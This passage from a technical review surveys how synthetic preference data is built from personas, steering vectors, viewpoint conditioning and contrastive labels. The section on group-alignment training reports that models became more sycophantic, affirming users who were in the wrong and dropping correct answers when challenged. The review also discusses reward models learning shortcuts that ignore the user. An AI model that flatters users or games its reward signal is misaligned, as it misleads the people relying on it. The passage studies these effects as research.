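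The researchers also varied the number of personas. With Qwen2.5-7B, coverage rose from 38% with one persona to 40% with two and 44% with three, but using six added less than one percentage point more. This is encouraging for preference data, where labellers see only a few candidates. When the personas had only a name, a core value and a right or duty, coverage with six fell to 36%, lower than with one complete persona.

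Zhong and colleagues merge six comments from these personas into a single balanced answer, and do not build preference data from them. Merging removes the differences that a labeller would need to see. A developer could stop one step earlier and use the six comments as candidate responses. The developer would first need to rewrite the comments as replies to a user, because each one gives a persona's opinion of the scenario.

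### Steering through activations

All of these methods describe a persona in text. A developer who has access to a model's weights can also steer its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each layer of the model represents every token as a list of numbers, about 4,000 of them in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists, and moving the activations in that direction makes the trait stronger in the model's writing.

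The usual way to find a direction is to compare responses with and without the trait. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, asked a model neutral questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. One set of instructions told it to show a trait, for instance a formal tone, and another told it to avoid the trait. A simulated judge removed the responses that had not followed the instructions. The researchers then averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens in each set of responses, and subtracted one average from the other:

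$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The result $v$ is called a steering vector. Both sets of responses are about coffee, so that part largely cancels out, and what remains is mostly the trait. When the model generates new text, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations $h$ at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here α sets the strength. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, averaging (3, 1) for formal responses and (1, 1) for informal ones. The vector would be (2, 0), and an α of 1.5 would add (3, 0) to each token's activations.

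An early version of the method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the difference in activations between just two prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs, which makes the vector less noisy. The main advantage for persona steering is that a developer can adjust α to produce mild and strong versions of the same trait, which is hard to do reliably with a written description.

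Subbiah and colleagues tested the method on 36 writing preferences with two small open models and found clear limits. Traits that affect a whole response, such as bullet points or a formal tone, were among the easiest to produce, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. If α was too high, the text became incoherent. Many vectors also worked less well on new tasks, such as writing emails or summaries, than on the short questions used to find them.

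Vectors interfere with one another, which is the most serious limit for personas. The researchers tried four ways of combining up to four vectors. With each method, adding vectors weakened the traits and made the text less coherent. A PERSONA profile has up to 33 attributes, so building one from separate vectors looks impractical. The tests also concerned style, and beliefs may behave differently.

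### Blending two personas

One way around this problem is to find a single vector for a whole persona. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) did this in *PersonaManifold* for about 2,000 personas in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three-quarters of the personas came from PersonaHub, a large collection of generated descriptions, and the rest were literary characters. Each persona answered 40 questions about everyday situations, such as what to do at a party where they know only the host. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each answer and subtracted the activations from an answer given without a persona. The average difference is the persona's vector, a single point in activation space.

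They then asked how to blend two personas. The simplest way is to move along the straight line between their points, so that the halfway blend is their average. This works if personas fill the space evenly, but Xu and colleagues found that they lie close to a curved surface. A straight line between two distant cities runs underground, where there are no cities. Similarly, the average of two personas may be far from any persona the model can express coherently.

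To stay on the surface, the researchers linked each persona to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through these links from one persona to the other, and smoothed it into a curve. They then steered the model with ten points along the curve and compared the results with ten points along the straight line. For the 50 pairs of personas where the two paths differed most, the results with Llama 3.1 8B were:

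| Path | Similarity of responses at each point (up to 1) | Steps where a personality trait moves towards the target |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.58 | 52% |
| Through neighbouring personas, unsmoothed | 0.67 | 58% |
| Curved | 0.72 | 69% |

The curved path also did better than the straight one in the other two models. Much of the gain in the first column came from staying near existing personas. When the curve was almost straight, the two methods gave similar results. Three human raters also found dialogues from the curved path more natural, rating them 3.82 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.41 for the straight path.

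The first measure, which Xu and colleagues call coherence, is how similar a blended persona's responses are over 20 turns of dialogue, so a persona that repeated itself would score very well. The human ratings are better evidence that the blends are usable, though neither result shows that a blend resembles a real person. For preference data, blending could supply candidate responses between two extremes, such as a reply to the grieving user that mentions faith but does not dwell on it. Xu and colleagues did not build any preference data this way.

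### Steered activations and preference data

A brief literature search found no preference dataset built from responses generated by steering a model's activations towards a persona. Researchers have more often done the reverse, using pairs of responses to find the steering vector. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) treats a real tutor's reply to a student as the preferred response and the model's own reply as the rejected one. It uses a loss similar to DPO's to fit a vector that makes the tutor's reply more likely, with a separate strength for each tutor. *SYNC* (2026) also fits persona vectors with a DPO loss. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses the same texts for and against a value both as DPO pairs and to derive a steering vector.

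*VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the reverse, using reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses at different steering strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each response gets a reward for being correct, plus a bonus proportional to its steering strength. If a correct answer gets 1 and the bonus equals the strength, a correct answer steered at 0.3 gets 1.3 and one steered at −0.3 gets 0.7. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, so the model gradually learns to show the trait without steering. Steering also makes a rare trait more likely to appear among the samples. The tests covered traits such as verbosity and technical expertise on mathematics and general knowledge questions, but did not involve personas or opinions.

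Other researchers have created training data from activations for different purposes. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) makes new preference pairs by slightly altering the numerical representations of existing responses. This method produces no text for labellers to read. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) uses steering to generate text in languages with little training data.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared steering with prompting as a source of training data. They generated examples of bad behaviour, such as toxic or sycophantic responses, and used them to train models that detect it. Steering produced better detectors than prompting for three of the four kinds of behaviour, but only with the right settings, and just 41 of the 136 combinations they tried did better than prompting. Stronger steering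 also made the responses less diverse, although the study measured diversity by repeated words and phrases, which mainly reflects surface differences. Still, a developer who raises α to make a persona easier to recognise should check whether its responses to different prompts have started to sound the same.

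## Conditioning on a viewpoint

View conditioning requires the model to infer less than persona steering does, because the instruction states the opinion or approach. Singh and colleagues used view conditioning in few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), which trains a model on more than a million synthetic preferences to adapt to individual users. They then tested the trained model with real people.

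### From one question to several viewpoints

One of their example questions is "What should I do this weekend in San Francisco?" In the first step, a model lists possible views, such as exploring museums and galleries, going on a hike, or enjoying a ten-course dinner. In the second step, a separate prompt repeats the question and adds one of the views. Given the museum view, the model recommended the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, the de Young Museum and the Asian Art Museum. The same prompt with the hiking view would produce a second candidate response. The first step is a small case of joint generation, because the model writes all the views in one list.

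A developer might instead describe two people, such as a 30-year-old accountant and a 55-year-old teacher. Neither description mentions how the person likes to spend a weekend, so the model may have both visit the Golden Gate Bridge. Singh and colleagues had this problem with their personas, which at first contained little beyond age, gender and location. Stating the view in the prompt avoids it if the model follows the instruction, but models in a Malaysian study often did not follow the stances assigned to them.

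To compare the methods, the researchers generated ten responses to each of 100 questions and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. A score of 1 would mean the responses were identical.

| How the responses were generated | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| One small model, temperature 0.3 | 0.96 |
| Same model, temperature 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Same model, persona steering | 0.81 |
| Same model, view conditioning | 0.78 |
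| Several models, view conditioning | 0.71 |

Steering with either views or personas helped far more than raising the temperature. Views beat personas by only 0.03, and the personas in this test were vague, so more detailed ones might have done as well.

The two methods also overlap in practice. For the question "How can I travel around Europe on a budget?", the listed viewpoints include a student backpacker, a family looking for activities for children, and a luxury traveller hunting for bargains, all of which are short personas. They produce distinct responses because each mentions a trait that matters for this question, which a general profile might leave out.

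### Making vague personas consistent

To label the responses, Singh and colleagues created 1,500 personas and had GPT-4o choose between responses on each persona's behalf. Vague descriptions were a problem here too, because they could lead to inconsistent choices. If a description omits diet, GPT-4o might choose vegan cake recipes for a persona in one pair and a steakhouse in another.

Singh and colleagues fixed this by refining the personas. GPT-4o reads a persona's description and a pair of responses. If the description shows which response the persona would prefer, GPT-4o labels the pair. Otherwise it picks a response at random and adds a detail to the description so that a later judge would make the same choice. In one example, the persona is a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals, and the question is how to start a career in digital marketing. One response recommends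 practical work for small businesses, and the other recommends starting a blog. GPT-4o adds the sentence "She prefers hands-on experiences and connecting with local communities" to her description. After many such pairs, GPT-4o relabels the persona's data using the finished description.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked GPT-4o for the same label ten times and calculated the entropy of its answers. If it picks one response with probability $p$, the entropy is

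$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p) \ln (1-p)$$

The entropy of the judge's answers is 0.69 when the judge is split evenly and 0 when it always gives the same answer. Refinement lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.13, which is like going from a 66–34 split to 97–3.

The labels are therefore much more repeatable, but they may not match the preferences of any real person. Many of the added details were chosen at random, and some of the profiles are odd. One describes a 56-year-old Swiss financial analyst who likes local cuisine and films with social commentary and "appreciates character customization", presumably in video games. The procedure does not ensure that such odd combinations are as common among the personas as they are among real people.

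The complete dataset has about 1.38 million examples across three tasks. View conditioning produced the responses for only one task, called Roleplay, which has about 420,000 examples of general questions. The other two tasks used persona steering to produce reviews that vary in length and in how positive they are, and explanations for readers with different levels of education.

### Learning from a few choices

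Each FSPO training example contains several earlier choices by one user, a new question, and two responses to it. The model learns to favour the response this user prefers. For instance, a user might have chosen taking the children to a museum over a bar crawl. When the same user asks for a plan for a five-day trip to Mexico, the preferred response recommends family activities on the Riviera Maya and the rejected one recommends the nightlife in Cancún. After training on many users, the model can infer a new user's tastes from their choices without further training. Eight two-way choices can form 256 different patterns, so even a short history can distinguish many users.

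The training uses a relative of DPO called IPO. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it computes

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and minimises $\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$. Here $x$ includes the user's earlier choices as well as the question. DPO always favours a larger gap $h$, while IPO aims for a fixed one. The difference hardly mattered, since FSPO did almost as well with DPO.

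In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user based on their choices, then uses that description to answer. Singh and colleagues trained this step by rewarding descriptions closer in meaning to the true persona. One true persona was a 53-year-old travel blogger who likes dark humour. The model described someone who values nature, human connection and personal growth, which captures some of her outlook but leaves out her blog and her dark humour.

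### Win rates with synthetic and real users

In the synthetic tests, GPT-4o read each persona's full description and compared FSPO's response with that of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the small model that FSPO started from. The results on Roleplay, for users and questions held back from training, were:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Ordinary IPO, no information about the user | 72.4% |
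| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model, given the true persona | 90.9% |

FSPO's reported win rate averages 87% over all the paper's tasks. However, ordinary IPO won 72.4% of comparisons without any information about the user, so much of FSPO's lead over the original model may come from responses that most personas like. Including the user's choices added about 10 percentage points, and including the written description as well brought the gain to about 18 in total.

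For the human study, the researchers recruited 50 people through the online platform Prolific, balanced by gender and continent. Each participant first chose between two responses to each of nine questions. The FSPO model used these choices to personalise its answers to 11 further questions, and the participant compared each answer with one from a baseline model. The order of questions and responses was random. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% with a model fine-tuned to imitate responses from the same dataset, which gives the reported average of 70%. In a statistical test, the probability of such a result by chance was about 6 in a billion, but this overstates the certainty somewhat because the test treats all choices as independent and each person made several.

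The researchers told the original model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO did, and they matched the number of views in the two competing responses. This stops a response from winning through its length or layout. But a chatbot would normally answer the San Francisco question with several suggestions, and the study does not show that people prefer one well-chosen suggestion to a list.

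The human study also does not separate the effect of personalisation from that of generally better answers, because participants never compared FSPO with the ordinary IPO model, which had done well in the synthetic test. A simple check would be to personalise some answers using another participant's choices. If people liked those just as much, the model would not be responding to individual taste.

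Singh and colleagues consider both diversity and consistency crucial for transfer from synthetic to real users, but no experiment isolates the effect of either. They did not train a model on responses generated without view conditioning or on labels from unrefined personas, so the contribution of the viewpoints is unknown. They varied only the amount of data and the number of earlier choices. The Roleplay win rate rose from 70.1% with a tenth of the data to 78.3% with half, and from 65.7% with one earlier choice to 72.1% with four.

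The study also covered only recommendations, such as films and travel, and avoided politics and values. For more contested subjects, the best evidence is a separate test on PRISM, the dataset of real people's conversations. FSPO correctly predicted 82.8% of held-back choices in that test, compared with 61.7% for ordinary IPO. People's earlier choices are evidently a good guide to their later ones. But PRISM has its own candidate responses, so this result doesn't test view conditioning.

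### Imagining the user before answering

View conditioning usually takes two prompts, but a model can also consider what different users might want and answer in a single pass. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) used this approach to build preference data for 50 famous people. They began with 11 subjects on which people differ, such as diet and politics. GPT-4 divided each subject into categories and named a well-known person for each category, such as Bernie Sanders for liberal politics. It also wrote 200 questions per person, half suited to that person's interests and half shared with the others chosen for the same subject.

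Zephyr-7B, the model the researchers wanted to train, then wrote the responses without any information about who was asking. The researchers prompted it to consider how users might expect different answers. It produced 50 responses per question, and the researchers kept four that differed in meaning and received similar scores from a general reward model. Requiring similar scores makes a response less likely to be chosen simply because it is better written. GPT-4 then chose the response each person would like best, and human annotators agreed with its choices 78% of the time.

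People in the same group have the same four responses to a shared question, so one person's preferred response can be another's rejected response. This gives a sharper contrast than PERSONA's pairs.

The researchers trained one model on everyone's preferences, placing a short description of the person before each question. GPT-4 had inferred the description from a few of the person's choices, without seeing their name. For people left out of training, the model's responses won 64% of comparisons with the original model. They also won 68% against the same trained model without the description, so the description itself made a difference. The human study of FSPO lacks such a comparison. In this study, however, GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the responses, and the test used only two questions per person.

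Tang and colleagues found that their method changed the content of responses much more than the style. This suits the study of opinions, but it leaves out people who mainly care about tone or format. They also note that all four responses to a question may be poor, in which case the label only identifies the least bad one.

### Responses tied to survey answers

An opinion survey contains a list of views and how many people hold each one. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used both in *No Preference Left Behind*. They took questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one as small talk and write a response for every possible answer. They then made preference pairs for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa by drawing the preferred answer according to its share of the country's population and the rejected answer at random from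 the rest.

One question asks how well the European Union has responded to climate change. In the survey data, 56% answered "somewhat good job" and 8% "very bad job". When these two answers meet in a pair, the first is preferred 56 / (56 + 8) = 87.5% of the time. Standard DPO turns this modest difference into an extreme one. For any answers A and B with population shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, the fitted reward gap is $\log(p_A/p_B)$, so the best possible model multiplies the starting ratio of their probabilities by

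$$\left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β set to 0.1 and a ratio of 7 between the two shares, the multiplier is $7^{10}$, or about 280 million. Real training stops far short of that multiplier, but it pushes the model in the same direction, and the minority view almost disappears.

Their alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), makes the model state an opinion before it writes the response. One part of the loss brings the probability of each opinion close to its share in the survey. The other part is DPO with the preferred opinion in the context. A pair that favours "very bad job" no longer conflicts with one that favours "somewhat good job", because the model learns each preference under a different stated opinion.

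Yao and colleagues measured the distance between each model's opinions and those in the survey, where 0 means a perfect match. For US opinions and the larger of their two models, the distance was 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.35 after DPO and 0.07 after GDPO. The order was the same for both models in all three countries.

These figures describe the model's stated opinions, which its responses did not always follow. A simulated judge found that only 57% to 59% of the larger model's responses expressed the stated opinion. The training data may partly explain this. One question asks whether people associate being nationalistic with Americans. The response written for "yes" says that nationalism can be divisive and that not all Americans embrace it. The response for "no" says that some Americans identify strongly with their country, but that this isn't a blanket endorsement of nationalism.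 A reader could easily match each response to the wrong answer.

### Keeping only committed replies

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by removing vague responses. The researchers started with 1,506 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. A model rewrote each question as a message to a chatbot, then wrote several replies supporting each answer option. It was prompted to argue for the option and not to present both sides. A simulated judge sorted the replies into stances, hedges and refusals, and the researchers kept only the stances. If an option had no replies left, they dropped the whole question, which left 1,330 questions.

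The replies became preference data for 13 demographic groups, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. In each pair, the preferred reply supports the group's most common answer and the rejected reply supports another. The researchers used only questions on which the compared groups' most common answers differed. For each group, they trained two versions of each of four small open models, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO. For comparison, they also gave the unmodified models a one-line persona for each group, such as "Political leaning: Democrat", which brought the total to 156 versions.

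On 265 held-back questions, the original models favoured a group's most common answer about 40% of the time on average. The one-line persona raised this to 41%, supervised fine-tuning to 45% and DPO to 47%. The gains were unequal, even though groups of the same type had the same number of training pairs:

| Group | Original models | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% |
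| Women | 39% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 44% |

The differences between political groups and between men and women were clear in all four models. Differences by education and income were too small to distinguish from chance. Zhao and colleagues caution that unequal gains are not necessarily unfair, because some groups may disagree more among themselves or start with opinions further from the model's.

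### Effects on sycophancy

The study's main purpose was to test whether this training also makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers compared each trained model with its original version on prompts that did not state the user's group.

Three of their seven measures concern social situations. The models responded to 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong. A simulated judge scored each response from 1 to 5 for validation (how warmly it affirms the poster), indirectness (how much it hedges) and framing (how far it accepts the poster's account).

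The other four measures concern facts. For 1,002 questions, the user either gave no opinion, suggested the right answer, doubted the right answer, or suggested a wrong one. The researchers recorded the average change in accuracy over all three kinds of hint, and the drop in accuracy from the two misleading kinds. For another 1,000 questions, the user challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?", and the researchers recorded the overall drop in accuracy and how often a correct answer became wrong.

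The effect of training on sycophancy depended on the target group. The differences between groups were larger than chance would explain for validation and for both measures of how models respond to a challenge. After DPO, models trained on Republican answers became less validating in all four cases, while models trained on Democratic answers became more validating in three. The gap between them was about 0.3 points. When challenged, the Democratic versions changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 10% of questions, compared with 13% for the Republican versions.

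Within most groups, some measures rose while others fell, so a single average can hide large changes. Nine of the 52 DPO models were almost unchanged on average, although at least one measure for each had moved by more than a standard deviation.

The training method made a larger difference than the group did. Averaged over all models and groups, the results were:

| Measure | One-line persona | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
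|---|---|---|---|
| Indirectness (1–5) | 3.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Validation (1–5) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Framing (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Accuracy lost to misleading hints (percentage points) | 4.1 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced indirectness in all 52 of its models, by more than a point. But these models also accepted the author's account slightly more and lost more accuracy to misleading hints. They probably became blunter because hedged replies had been removed from the data they learned to imitate. Both replies in each DPO pair are equally committed, so the contrast between them carries little information about hedging. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they point out that DPO also keeps a model closer to its starting point.

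Some of the changes in the social scores may reflect views the models learned in training rather than sycophancy. In one post, an employee had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and later got into a dispute with his supervisor about his lunch break. The Democratic version of one model told him he was "not the bad guy", while the Republican version stressed workplace policies. The most similar question in the training data asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family, and the two groups preferred opposite answers. The models may therefore have learned different views about work without becoming more or less sycophantic. The factual measures avoid this ambiguity because their questions have correct answers.

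The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences between groups could be due to chance variation in training. This is less likely for the clearest results, which were similar across four separately developed models.

### What a list of viewpoints leaves out

When a model writes the list of views, the candidate responses cover only the views it lists. If it suggests museums, hikes and restaurants for a weekend in San Francisco, a user who would rather volunteer at a food bank has no suitable option. Singh and colleagues reply that their refinement step picks preferences at random, so a persona can have any combination of choices and need not follow a stereotype. But random choice only recombines responses the model has already written. Three questions with two responses each give eight combinations, all built from the same six responses. Singh and colleagues also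 suggest having experts supervise the viewpoints in fields such as medicine, which would help more.

Survey questions bring in views from outside the model, but only those that the survey's designers thought to include as options, and few everyday requests have a matching survey question. The filter for committed replies narrows the range further. A model is most likely to hedge or refuse when an option is offensive or extreme, so the 176 questions that Zhao and colleagues dropped may include some of those on which people differ most.

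In their pairs, the chosen response is also always the group's most common answer and the rejected one is the minority's, so a group split 51 to 49 produces the same kind of data as one split 95 to 5. GDPO's pairs preserve these proportions.

Forcing each response to commit to a viewpoint also removes ambivalence. Suppose someone feels torn about moving closer to ageing parents and asks whether they should. If one candidate argues for moving and the other for staying, the person's choice shows which way they lean, but not that they wanted help weighing the two. Such people may be common. In the five-country study by Zhang and colleagues, which offered balanced responses, most people's scores were near the middle.

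A developer can keep this option by treating balance as a viewpoint, with an instruction to weigh both sides. The filter would then have to accept a mixed reply when the assigned view is mixed. Yao and colleagues do something similar by including "Depends on the situation" and "don't know" responses in their list of opinions.

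## Turning responses into preference labels

A pair of responses needs a label before a model can learn from it. Suppose a developer has a religious and a secular reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" and wants to record which one the religious widow would prefer. The cheapest method is to label by construction, which means marking the religious reply as preferred because the model wrote it for her. The developer can also give her description and both replies to a simulated judge, or ask real people. The first two methods can label millions of pairs, but both depend on a model's prediction of what she would like.

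### Labels from the instruction

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method of labelling by construction in *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation). The method gives a base model two opposite instructions for each prompt. To make a model less harmful, the researchers added a short note in brackets before the reply, asking for a harmless response in one case and a harmful one in the other. They labelled the response to the positive instruction as preferred, trained a reward model on the pairs, and then used reinforcement learning in the usual way.

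The main alternative was to sample two responses to the same prompt and have a model judge which was better, but with a small model this produced unreliable labels. In one conversation, a user wanted to make a damaging claim about someone. Both independently sampled responses went along with it, yet the judge gave one a 58% chance of being better. With RLCD, one response called it a bad idea and warned of the consequences, while the other began "By all means, please do".

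Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the instructions:

1. The positive instruction should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality.
2. The wording of the two instructions should otherwise be as similar as possible.

The second rule prevents unrelated differences between the responses. If the positive instruction also included a request for more detail, the preferred responses would usually be longer, and the reward model might learn to favour length. The researchers suggest that this rule often deserves more attention than the first, because a small change in wording was enough to produce a useful contrast.

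### Why opposite instructions give cleaner labels

The paper explains the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a response's quality varies around an average set by its instruction, and a judge sees that quality with a random error. The variation and the error each have a standard deviation of 1. If two responses come from the same instruction, the judge picks the better one 75% of the time. When their true qualities differ by 0.2 or less, this falls to 53%.

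A label by construction doesn't need a judge. It is correct whenever the response to the positive instruction really is better. If the average qualities under the two instructions are $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the chance of this is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With no gap between the averages, half the labels are correct. A gap of about 0.95 matches the judge's 75%, and a gap of 3 gives 98%. Even the close pairs are then correct 57% of the time. The drawback of a large gap is that few pairs are close, so the reward model gets little practice at fine distinctions.

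Real labels were much less accurate. Yang and colleagues checked them against a separate reward model trained on human preferences. When a 7-billion-parameter model generated the data, the reward model agreed with 54% of RLCD's labels for harmlessness and 68% for helpfulness. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it agreed with 60% and 74%. In all four cases, it agreed less often with the judge's labels for independently sampled pairs, at 44% to 66%.

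People then made 200 comparisons per task between the models trained on each kind of data. The two models' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie.

| Task | RLCD against judged pairs, data from 7B model | RLCD against judged pairs, data from 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.6 to 3.4 | 4.7 to 4.3 |
| Helpfulness | 5.9 to 3.1 | 4.5 to 4.5 |
| Story outlines | 6.0 to 3.0 | 4.8 to 4.2 |

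RLCD's large lead almost disappeared when a bigger model generated and judged the data, and another experiment suggests why. The researchers kept RLCD's pairs but replaced the original labels, which came from the instructions, with a judge's. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the outputs of models trained on the original labels in 86% to 89% of comparisons. With the 30B model, it preferred them in 55% for harmlessness, 47% for helpfulness and only 36% for story outlines. The larger model judged well enough that the instructions were no longer clearly the better source of labels.

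Current models are far more capable than either of these, so a weak judge is little reason now to label by construction. The method is still cheap, and opposite instructions still make responses easier for any labeller to tell apart.

### A shortcut in PERSONA's labels

In PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues assigned labels by construction, always marking the rewrite for a persona as preferred to GPT-4's default response. This probably satisfies the first rule, since GPT-4 had access to the profile when rewriting. It breaks the second rule because the rewrite is also a shorter, revised version of the default response.

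As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 play each persona and choose between the two responses. It picked the rewrite 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had written both responses, so the same assumptions about what each persona would like may have shaped both the rewrites and the choices. It could also have reached 96% by favouring shorter or more polished text.

Besides using length, a reward model could learn to recognise rewritten text and give every rewrite a higher reward than the default response. It would then rank every training pair correctly, and its loss would approach zero as the gap in rewards grew. It would also rank every test pair correctly, because the test pairs have the same form. But it would rank any two responses the same way for the widow as for the engineer.

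Comparing rewrites made for two different personas would expose the problem. A reward model should prefer the widow's rewrite when given her profile and the engineer's when given his. A model that ignores the profile ranks the two rewrites the same way both times, so it gets one of the two comparisons right, and its accuracy is 50% whatever shortcut it uses.

PERSONA already contains the material for this test. It has about 79 personas for each training question, which gives roughly 3,000 possible pairs of rewrites per question. A developer would need to choose personas who want different things, because rewrites for two devout retirees might be interchangeable. The developer could also train on these pairs, which would remove the shortcut from the training data.

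### What a reward model can guess without the user

Another way to look for shortcuts is to hide the user's details and see how much accuracy remains. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, did this with 2,830 questions, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and another that avoided it, and the first counted as preferred. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for general quality, but the preferred ones scored higher, at about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness compared with 4.4.

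Without any information about the user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the preferred response up to 76% of the time. It had also written the responses. Ma and colleagues attribute this result to overlap between personal and general preferences. For example, one user wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which many readers with the same problem would also want.

The researchers also tested whether style alone could predict the labels. Simple classifiers that used only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of", or measurements such as sentence length, were right 61% to 65% of the time. Rewording the responses changed the reward models' accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. Style therefore carries some information about the labels, but the reward models do not seem to depend on the exact wording. A score of 80% on these pairs would be only slightly better than a model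 can achieve without information about who the user is.

### How well simulated judges predict individuals

The same benchmark shows that a simulated judge benefits from a list of what the user wants. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose to 98–99% when it received the user's list of points. Reward models given a profile of ten relevant questions from the user's history generally did worse than with no profile. Adding a separate model trained to turn the profile into a list of likely wishes made up for this loss and often gave better results than using no profile.

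Judges are therefore very good at applying a stated preference but much worse at inferring one from a person's background. A judge may not be able to tell from a widow's description whether she wants a chatbot to discuss her faith. The 98–99% figure doesn't measure how well the judge predicts people's choices, because the labels came from the same lists the judge received.

Evidence about real individuals is harder to find. The participants in PERSONA's human check did not give their own preferences. FSPO made accurate predictions for real people, but it used their earlier choices rather than descriptions of them.

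### Labels that fit together

A simulated judge usually labels each pair separately, so its labels for one persona may conflict. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) instead look for a set of labels that make sense together. They apply the method to groups, such as Nigerians or Republicans, and use a base model because they expect it to keep more of the variety in human opinion.

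The search starts with random labels for a set of survey questions or response pairs. It then looks for labels that the base model can predict from one another. In outline, it tries to maximise

$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other items and their labels})$$

where $y_i$ is the label for item $x_i$. For instance, if the other labels show a group that favours higher taxes and more public spending, the model will probably expect support for a larger health budget. The search changes labels one at a time and keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck. The researchers run the search from eight random starting points and keep the best result.

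They then put the labelled items in a prompt as examples and asked an instruction-trained model about new items. With Llama 3.1 70B, these examples worked about as well as examples with the group's true majority answers. Accuracy was 71.7% with the labelled items and 71.2% with the true majority answers on an international opinion survey, 81.9% and 81.0% on a US one, and 78.7% and 79.2% on pairs of responses. The model's open-ended answers scored 4.29 and 4.44 out of 5.

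To separate coherence from accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues randomly altered the labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate. Accuracy on new items fell by about eight percentage points on both surveys and by less on the other tests. Scattered errors evidently do more harm than errors that fit a pattern. This is useful for building preference data, but it also means that coherent labels can be consistently wrong.

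The method did not significantly improve accuracy for Nigeria, Russia or US Independents, and accuracy fell for Brazil. The smallest of the six models did worse with the examples than without them on three of the four tests. A little human input helped for Nigeria. When the researchers supplied the true answers to four questions on which the model's predictions were least certain, accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points to 70%. With four randomly chosen questions, it reached only 42%.

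All of these labels describe group majorities. Individuals often hold views that don't fit together neatly, and a search for coherence would tend to remove the inconsistencies. If a devout churchgoer wants purely practical advice about grief, the search may change her label for that preference to match her other answers.

### Working backwards from a finished pair

The response pairs in that study came from a dataset by Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025). In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, they start with a labelled pair and ask a model to describe, for each response, someone who would prefer it, instead of starting with a persona and choosing a response.

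In one pair, a user asks whether brownies would be suitable for a school cake drive. The preferred response just says yes, while the rejected one adds that the brownies may need individual packaging. The model infers that a person who values simple, direct answers would choose the first, and a practical person who cares about logistics would choose the second. The pair thus produces two labelled examples, with the originally rejected response preferred in the second.

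The researchers tested nine models on advice questions, Reddit posts, chatbot conversations and memory aids for vocabulary. To check a description of a person, they gave it to GPT-4o with both responses and asked which one that person would prefer. GPT-4o picked the intended response for 91% of the descriptions from Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model tested. This shows that the descriptions fit the responses, but not that they explain the original labellers' choices.

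A doctoral student rated 80 of the descriptions and found those for preferred and rejected responses similarly plausible, but expected fewer people to match the ones for rejected responses. On the advice questions, words such as "meticulous" were typical in descriptions of people who would prefer the chosen responses, while "concise" was typical in descriptions of people who would prefer the rejected ones. Much of the difference between chosen and rejected responses in the original data was therefore in length and detail.

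Balepur and colleagues next trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the preferred responses and their inferred personas, and then applied DPO. They left out the personas for rejected responses during training because those responses were lower quality on average and adding them did not help much. They compared this model with one trained by ordinary DPO, giving both a persona at test time.

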